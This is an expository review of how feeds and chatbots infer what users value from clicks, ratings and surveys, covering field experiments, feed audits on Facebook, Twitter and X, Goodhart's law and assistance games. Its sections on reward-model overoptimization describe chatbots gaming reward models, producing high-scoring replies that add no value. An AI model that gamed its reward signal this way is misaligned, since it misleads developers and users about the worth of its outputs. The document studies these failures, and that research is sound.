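In a separate treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now therefore makes people use them less later, as one would expect of a habit. The researchers combined the two treatments in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account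 for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than double the limits' direct effect of 22 minutes, because in the model overuse also strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The 48-minute estimate therefore depends more on assumptions than the 22-minute one.

Self-control problems also affected some people much more than others. In *Digital addiction*, a later brief for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An operator who discounted everyone's viewing time by 31% would be wrong about most users.

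Most of this evidence against trusting behaviour also comes from behaviour, since participants chose both to watch and to set limits, and both were real choices. But an operator's log mainly records choices people make while using the product, and few that they make beforehand. Letting users set binding limits would add some of those earlier choices to the log.

The results don't show that social media is bad for its users overall. The 2026 brief puts the welfare loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cites estimates that individual platforms are worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to their users. Paying people to cut their use raised an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary), mainly by improving concentration. It had no significant effect on happiness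 or life satisfaction.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before much of the growth in short-form video, so the size of the effect may be different now. Participants had volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the use they called ideal. The researchers expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. An operator that counted clicks or asked about enjoyment would therefore have picked the version people were less willing to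 use again.

### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* generalizes these examples. An inversion problem arises when a developer cares about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, but has data only on behaviour and must infer the state from it. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return. To convert that time into a distance, the crew need to know how fast sound travels in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. They could not learn that speed by recording more echoes. Similarly, recording more clicks improves predictions of clicking, but the developer still needs a theory of how preferences lead to clicks to infer the preferences.

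The problem extends beyond feeds. To automate the reading of X-rays, developers usually train a model on radiologists' diagnoses. They want the model to learn the radiologists' expertise, but the diagnoses also reflect tiredness and bias. Studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. According to *The Inversion Problem*, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working, so the model learns from diagnoses made by tired radiologists just as it does from those made by rested ones. The child protection tool in Colorado, which learned from officials' past decisions, has a similar weakness.

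The paper's best evidence about feeds comes from an audit of Facebook that Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan published in 2022. They compared the algorithm that ranks posts from a user's friends with the one that suggests new friends. In the United States, the feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the posts. A second audit found the same pattern in India, where the feed ranked posts from Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. The friend suggestions did not show the same bias.

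The researchers' explanation is that people scroll through a feed almost automatically, which lets unconscious bias influence them more, but think before adding a friend. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so comparing them is not enough to establish this explanation. But in a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports it.

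If haste is the cause, operators could get closer to users' considered preferences by giving more weight to slower actions. Reading an article to the end usually takes more deliberation than clicking on it, so if many people click on an article but few finish it, there is reason to doubt that they value it. According to the paper, this approach reduces bias but doesn't remove it, because even the slowest action in the log may be partly automatic. Estimating what people would choose with full deliberation requires a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour, which psychologists have mostly not yet developed.

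Partial solutions can still help. Researchers used eye-tracking to measure how strongly people favour search results near the top of the page, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for this bias, without having to understand everything else about what a searcher wanted.

A developer who corrects for impulse has to decide which behaviour was a mistake, which brings back the objection about paternalism. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) write that leaving choices alone respects people's differences but does little about their mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They suggest that algorithms could instead act as partners in thought, helping each person work out what they would endorse on reflection, though the conversation might also change what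 that person wants.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

To compare Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users say they want, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, hiding them from view while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, the questions included whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

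Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. After reading the ranked feed, readers felt angrier and more anxious, but also slightly happier, and they felt worse about their political opponents.

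People said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which made the ranking look like a clear improvement. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people said they wanted, but a poor one for the posts that made them angriest.

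The researchers then took the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and built an alternative feed from the 10 that the person most wanted. These tweets were less partisan than those in Twitter's ranking and expressed more happiness, less anger and less hostility between political groups.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from the new feed containing fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Asking people what they wanted therefore gave them a more comfortable feed, but one that may have done more to reinforce what they already believed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell considerably and the feed was no more like-minded than the other two.

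This result conflicts with the Facebook audit, in which following stated preferences would have given people more posts from outside their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately but favour their own race or religion more automatically. If so, slowing people down would reduce some kinds of bias and leave others in place.

The new feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search many more tweets and might find civil ones from the other political side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study measured reactions to single tweets rather than lasting effects. Some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political fights. The audit shows that engagement and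 stated preference favour different posts, but not which is closer to what is good for the user.

### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study of the same platform, now called X. The researchers asked people about their values in general instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, who answered questions on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dependability, and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human labels identified the values that each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

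They compared these results with each person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed, with no difference between the parties, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that suited them less.

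The researchers also recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours, and found that the kind of engagement mattered.

| Rank correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

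Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm could treat an objection as strong evidence that the user wants similar posts, and then show them more to object to. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because, according to the study, posts expressing Republican values attract most of the engagement on X.

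Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary of the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support so broad a claim, since likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched people's values. The misreading seems to come from the weight the ranking function gave to replies, which an operator can change while still using engagement data.

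The evidence that X promoted posts at odds with users' values is fairly strong, at least for Democrats. A replication found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence that replies caused this is much weaker. The engagement data contain only 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the comparison uses about 65 replies. The study was also observational, so the algorithm may have favoured certain values for other reasons, such as their popularity across the platform. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the proposed loop experimentally.

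Some support for this came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study on August 18, 2026. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Bier said it was "no longer true" that the algorithm favoured replies. He agreed that the model predicting replies had been the largest reason people saw posts designed to enrage them, and said X had known that angry replies were bringing people more of these posts. The previous month, X had multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that X itself had not formally responded.

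Bier was in a position to know what the reply model did, so his account of the cause deserves some weight. But he gave no data on the size of the improvement, and the study's feeds date from almost two years before the change, so neither source shows how well the current feed matches users' values.

X has apparently continued to adjust how it counts replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the company's public code from December 2026, Mick reports that a predicted reply between people who follow each other now counts for 20 points, about 28 times as much as a like, which counts for 0.708. He also describes a rule that gives a post no points for predicted replies if it appears to be fishing for them, though he could not confirm that the rule was in force. Both changes use context to judge what a reply means, which is a simple form of inversion. They would still misread some replies,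 such as those in a bitter argument between friends.

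## Why optimizing a feedback signal can reduce value

A signal that tracks user value across a system's current outputs may stop tracking it once an operator optimizes for it. On X, for example, the posts that people liked tended to match their stated values, but that correlation may not hold if an operator ranks posts by predicted likes. Optimization searches for outputs with unusually high scores, and an output may score highly because it is good, because the signal is in error, or because the output sacrifices something the signal doesn't measure. The harder an operator searches, the more these errors and sacrifices can matter. People often summarize the problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

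### Selecting for errors

Suppose that the signal for each output equals its value plus an error, and that the error is independent of the value. Both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The correlation between signal and value is then about 0.71, much higher than any of the correlations in the study of X. Yet an output with a signal of 4 has an expected value of only 2. Value and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of a high score. The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is

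expected value = signal × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

when both averages are 0. If the error had a variance of 3, the same output would have an expected value of 1.

Optimizing this signal still helps. If an operator picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, that output's expected value is about 2.3. This is less than the 3.2 the operator could expect by choosing on value directly, but much better than the 0 expected from a random pick. The operator will be disappointed only if they expected the output's value to match its score, which is about 4.6.

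Errors are more dangerous when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. For example, suppose one output in 10,000 has a glitch that adds 10 to its signal, whatever its value. An output with a signal of 4 almost certainly has no glitch, so its expected value is still 2. An output with a signal of 10 almost certainly has the glitch, because reaching 10 without it is millions of times less likely. Its expected value is therefore 0, the same as for an output picked at random.

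Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting outputs more strictly by a feedback score can eventually bring no gain in value. They assume that the score's errors are independent of value, and that extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values. If an operator accepts only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, the expected value of the accepted outputs eventually falls back to the average for all outputs. If the errors are instead light-tailed enough, and value has no upper limit, the expected value keeps rising.

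Developers who train chatbots on a reward model usually penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This is 0 when two models give every reply the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce a reply that the reward model mistakenly gives an enormous score. Its average score can then be made arbitrarily high without adding any value, while the divergence stays near zero.

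Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores for ordinary chatbot text looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore unlikely to explain those models' failures. But the theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think this is not true of real reward models.

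### Neglected qualities

A feedback signal's errors depend on value when the signal leaves out something users care about. Suppose a chatbot developer can divide 10 units of effort between candour, c, and pleasantness, p. The value to users is √c + √p, so each extra unit of effort on either quality adds less value than the one before. Users' ratings depend only on pleasantness.

| Candour | Pleasantness (the signal) | Value to users |
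|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A developer who starts in the top row and follows the ratings will improve the chatbot at first, which may convince everyone that the ratings are a good guide. Past the equal split, ratings keep rising while value falls, and a chatbot that maximizes pleasantness gives users less value than the one the developer started with.

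*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem, in which a person cares about several qualities of the world and a machine optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of every quality, but limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the machine settles in a final state, every quality the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level.

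That need not be a disaster. In the example, candour cannot fall below 0, so value cannot fall below 3.16. Under the paper's stronger theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if a neglected quality can get bad enough. The theorem holds when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, for example when extra amounts of each quality eventually add almost nothing for the resources they use. If a chatbot could move from withholding bad news to telling lies, the minimum value would be lower than in the table.

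Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of these, no matter which two, eventually leaves total value lower than it was at the start.

The theorem holds if the machine optimizes a fixed proxy as far as it can, and if the measured and neglected qualities compete for the same resources. Making an app load faster probably does little to reduce its candour with users, so the theorem gives no reason to worry about optimizing load time. But attention on a feed is limited, so the qualities plausibly do compete there.

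Choosing a better fixed proxy only partly solves this problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true objective. The paper shows that if a system can adopt any behaviour, only trivial proxies meet this standard. It concludes that developers must restrict what the system can do, limit how hard it optimizes, or use a method that doesn't rely on optimizing a reward.

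Another option is to keep changing the proxy. In the top row of the table, one more unit of pleasantness would add about 0.41 to value, and one more unit of candour about 0.16. The developer should therefore target pleasantness, but only until another unit of either would add the same value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly targeting whichever qualities currently matter most improves value, provided that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. To do this, the developer has to know how much users would gain from more candour, which the ratings don't measure.

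### Overoptimized reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers can optimize a chatbot against a reward model before quality falls. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized chatbots against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n replies and the reward model picks one. Finally, they checked the results with the gold model.

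As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in the gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to 0 when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

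Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because they imply that expected value always rises with the score. Larger reward models and more training comparisons each delayed the decline. Penalizing the trained model for diverging from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early.

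Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality can start to fall before such a method has finished its first pass through the training data.

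Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a formula for how the amount of feedback limits the gain. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

A developer with plenty of comparisons can gain by optimizing harder, but only until K exceeds log M. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the achievable gain, and further optimization only adds risk. Because this limit depends on log M, extra data raises it slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

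They tested the formula over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M for 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M for only 57%. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The result held when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

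The gold model was correct by definition in both studies, so neither could detect errors that real raters share, such as a preference for replies that only look right. Collecting more comparisons from raters with the same bias would teach a reward model that bias more accurately.

Fresh feedback helps to some extent. If developers divide the same amount of optimization into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey reports the same diminishing returns in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes other remedies, including merging reward models and accounting for uncertainty about replies unlike those in the training data. These remedies make the score harder to exploit,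 but developers still optimize the system for that score.

A theoretical paper suggests that optimizing an imperfect objective could become more dangerous as a system becomes able to do more things. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, in its model, an agent that optimizes such an objective over a large space of outcomes will very probably cause a catastrophe.

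### Feedback as evidence about an unknown goal

The main theoretical response is that a system should treat any signal as evidence about an unknown goal, not as the goal itself, and keep track of its uncertainty about that goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to the objectives that designers write down. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that simply maximized this function might drive into lava. Their robot instead assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so a penalty for it would have made no difference there, and leaving the penalty out isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

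In simulations, the robot planned for the worst of the reward functions that Alice could plausibly have meant. In the simplest versions, it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as the target. Planning for the worst would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to avoiding this.

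The same reasoning applies to a feed. If an operator set the weight on replies when most replies were friendly, that weight is weak evidence of what the operator wants when most replies are angry.

An assistance game extends the idea from a designer's instructions to everything a person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole strategy. A four-star rating may be a complaint from someone who gives almost everything five, but it is high praise from someone who rarely goes above three.

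Learning what people want becomes harder when a system serves many of them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that people with different goals may misrepresent their preferences to get the outcome they want, as voters sometimes do. They study whether people mislead the system less when doing so means choosing something they like less.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common formula for interpreting many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and link each option to the behaviour it stands for. If r(c) is how good that behaviour is for the person, the probability that the person chooses option c is

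P(c) = e<sup>β·r(c)</sup> / (sum of e<sup>β·r(c′)</sup> over every available option c′)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the overoptimization curves.)

Suppose a chatbot thinks a user is equally likely to prefer detailed or brief answers, and that the preferred kind is worth 1 more to the user than the other. The user picks a detailed answer. If β is 1, the probability that they prefer detail rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 3, it rises to 95%. The same choice is much stronger evidence when β is higher because the chatbot assumes the user chooses more carefully.

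The options can be implicit. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative is to let it continue, so the robot can infer that the person thought stopping was better than what it was about to do. The kind of feedback a person gives is also informative. If they could have corrected the robot's path instead, switching it off suggests that no available correction was good enough.

Jeon and colleagues tested this last idea on simulated people who could either stop a robot near lava or correct it. A robot that took into account which kind of feedback the person had not chosen usually learned more about the goal than one that didn't. But it did worse if the simulated person had chosen the kind of feedback at random. A user who leaves a chatbot instead of correcting it may think the conversation can't be fixed, or may have got what they came for.

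### Choosing the next question

A system that is uncertain about what someone wants can ask. To decide whether a question is worthwhile, it can calculate the expected value of information: how much better its decision will be, on average, if it hears the answer first. Consider again the student who asks a chatbot to solve a homework problem. The chatbot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants to learn and a 40% chance that she only wants the answer. Suppose that its options have these values for her:

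| Option | She wants to learn (60%) | She only wants the answer (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Give the full solution | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask, it should give a hint, for an expected value of 7.6. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it can give her the better option either way, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. Asking therefore adds 1.6, so the chatbot should ask if the interruption reduces the value to her by 1, but not if it reduces it by 2. If there are several possible questions, it should choose the one whose gain exceeds the loss from interrupting her by the most. Asking which textbook she uses would add nothing if the chatbot would give a hint whatever she said.

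Jeon and colleagues use a different criterion, expected information gain. The system asks for the kind of feedback it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the goal, with an adjustment for cost if necessary. This may favour a question that teaches the system a lot but doesn't change what it does. In their simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations of good behaviour were the most useful feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

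### When the model of the person is wrong

All these calculations require a model of how people produce feedback. Suppose that students answer the chatbot's question truthfully only 80% of the time, perhaps because some are embarrassed to admit that they just want the answer. The expected value after asking is then 7.92, so the question adds only 0.32, which is less than the 1 subtracted for asking. A chatbot that assumed perfect honesty would still ask, and would average 6.92 after the subtraction, which is worse than giving everyone a hint.

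If a system misinterprets feedback, more feedback can make it more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose a feed is built on the assumption that a user is twice as likely to reply to a kind of post if they want to see more of it, but this user is twice as likely to reply if they don't. Each reply doubles the system's estimate of the odds that the user wants more of these posts. After ten replies, a system that started at 50% assigns a 99.9% probability to the user wanting more, when the correct probability is 0.1%.

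The system will also have little reason to check. Even if stopping the posts would be worth 10 units to someone who didn't want them, it will value a perfectly reliable answer at only about 0.01 units. Expected value of information corrects only for uncertainty included in the system's estimates, so it gives no protection here.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a system is wrong about which options people were choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. A system that learns from search clicks can make the same mistake when people click on the top result without looking at the others.

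In simulated navigation tasks, the typical wrong assumption about a person's options did no harm, because the robot's best plan stayed the same. Some wrong assumptions made the robot overconfident, and others made it too cautious. In the worst cases, it treated the person's choice as evidence for the opposite of what they wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on safe behaviour when a person does something the robot had thought impossible. That would not help in the peanut example, because the robot already thought the person could buy the expensive pack.

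Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can lead a system to infer what someone wants very inaccurately. But their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they prove that the expected squared error about the person's goal is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model tightens the guarantee. Their experiments with simulated biases and real human data support this more hopeful result.

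Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less likely as an outcome gets better for the person, it does not become more likely again as the outcome improves further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Replies on a social feed may well break this condition, because people reply more to posts they love or hate than to posts in between. If so, the hopeful result would not apply to replies, one of the signals that feeds have relied on heavily.

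*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a related problem in simulations where a robot infers what a person wants from their behavior. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that treats this person as noisily rational, as the standard formula does, will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. When the robot knew how the person was irrational, some kinds of irrationality even improved its inferences.

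Treating feedback as evidence of what users value is better than maximizing it only if the system's model of how people behave is reasonably accurate or at least allows for enough uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model can infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand. A system could give some probability to replies expressing anger and some to their expressing interest. Ten replies alone would then not settle which was true, so the system would have a reason to ask the user about the posts themselves.

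## Surveys, quality scores and user controls in content feeds

Besides inferring what users value from clicks, feed operators can ask people about particular posts, score posts for quality, or let users adjust the feed themselves. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on how well these alternatives work. The evidence comes partly from a one-day workshop for 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Outsiders can't check much of what the participants reported, but the paper also cites published studies and leaked company documents.

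### Six metrics and four kinds of objective

The paper sorts the metrics that platforms use into six kinds.

| Metric | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether people choose to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users |
| Engagement | What a user does with an item | Clicks, likes, watch time |
| Quality score | How good or bad an item is, whoever sees it | Scores for clickbait, spam or informativeness |
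| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | Whether a post was worth their time |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform or their life | Satisfaction, well-being, experiences of bullying |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Following, blocking, "see less like this" |

An operator can "maximize" a metric in four different senses.

| Level | How the operator uses the metric | Typical metrics |
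|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | As a goal for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdback objective | To compare users who got a team's new features with a holdout group who didn't, usually over 6 to 12 months | Changes in daily users, posts viewed and quality |
| Launch objective | To decide whether to release a change, after a test of one or two weeks | Changes in clicks, posts viewed and quality |
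| Value function objective | As a term in the ranking function | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

One feed can therefore have several objectives. A company might set its staff the goal of raising daily users, release changes that raise clicks over two weeks, and rank posts by predicted likes and replies. The claim that it maximizes engagement would be true of the ranking function but not of the company's goal.

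*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains that platforms rank by predicted engagement because doing so increases retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But the usual feeds in such experiments also include quality scores and many other terms, so the drop can't be attributed to engagement predictions alone. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) argues that platforms need not choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones, because there are many better alternatives.

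### Quality scores

Some quality scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on raters' labels, and some from fixed rules. Operators often accept less engagement in the short run to show posts with higher quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues describe three cases in which a change had different results early on than it did later.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
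| In 2012, YouTube began to maximize a mix of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout group's |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | Posts viewed were up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

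A plausible explanation is that people click on clickbait right away but only gradually learn that they find the feed disappointing. A two-week launch test that counted clicks or viewing would probably have favoured the worse version in all three cases. The Facebook result is the most informative because the company assigned users at random and followed them for two years. YouTube's results come from the company's own accounts of decisions it was pleased with, and changes that never produced a benefit are less likely to become public.

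Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores, especially posts about politics or health. This relationship is hard to measure from a feed's own data. A feed may show a post because it is very engaging or because it is very good, so many of the posts shown are strong on only one. Quality and engagement can then appear negatively correlated among the posts shown even if they are unrelated among all the posts available.

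Operators can also base a post's quality score on which users approve of it. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 30% of each like post B. With equal numbers of each, A has the higher average approval, 35% to 30%. If the feed instead scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group, B wins by 30% to 10%. This approach is often called bridging-based ranking. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments appealing to a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying. Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts, uses a similar idea.

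A quality score doesn't depend on who is viewing the item, so it can't capture everything that matters to a particular user. For example, someone may want a trashy video after a hard day. Platforms also have other reasons to care about quality, such as satisfying advertisers and regulators, so a high score may partly reflect what those groups want.

### Surveys about single posts

An item-level survey collects a user's answers about one post, usually chosen at random. Random selection is an advantage over engagement data, in which a small group of very active users often accounts for most of the actions. Surveys can also cover what a click leaves unclear, as Milli and colleagues did in their audit of Twitter. But few users answer, and each answer covers only one post. To use surveys in ranking, an operator therefore trains a model on these answers to predict how each user would answer about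 each candidate post.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, although KGI describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive". One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. That is low, but it can still be useful because a feed has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the post with the highest prediction out of 500 should get an answer about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3 for a perfect predictor. Accuracy varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may fail for politics.

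Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent use of surveys in recommending short videos. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, largely from the main ranking model's predictions of behavior such as likes and watch time. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, this rose to 63.2%.

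The predicted answer is now one input to the ranking function. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports higher retention, without saying by how much. Cunningham and colleagues had found no clear public evidence that survey predictions improve retention, so this result partly fills that gap. The better ratings are less impressive because Meta had trained the model to predict ratings of this kind. They show that the prediction works, but not that users are better off in ways the survey question doesn't cover.

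Survey answers depend heavily on the question asked. Workshop participants had often seen users answer very differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would anger other people. People also tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to distinguish a decent post from an excellent one. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

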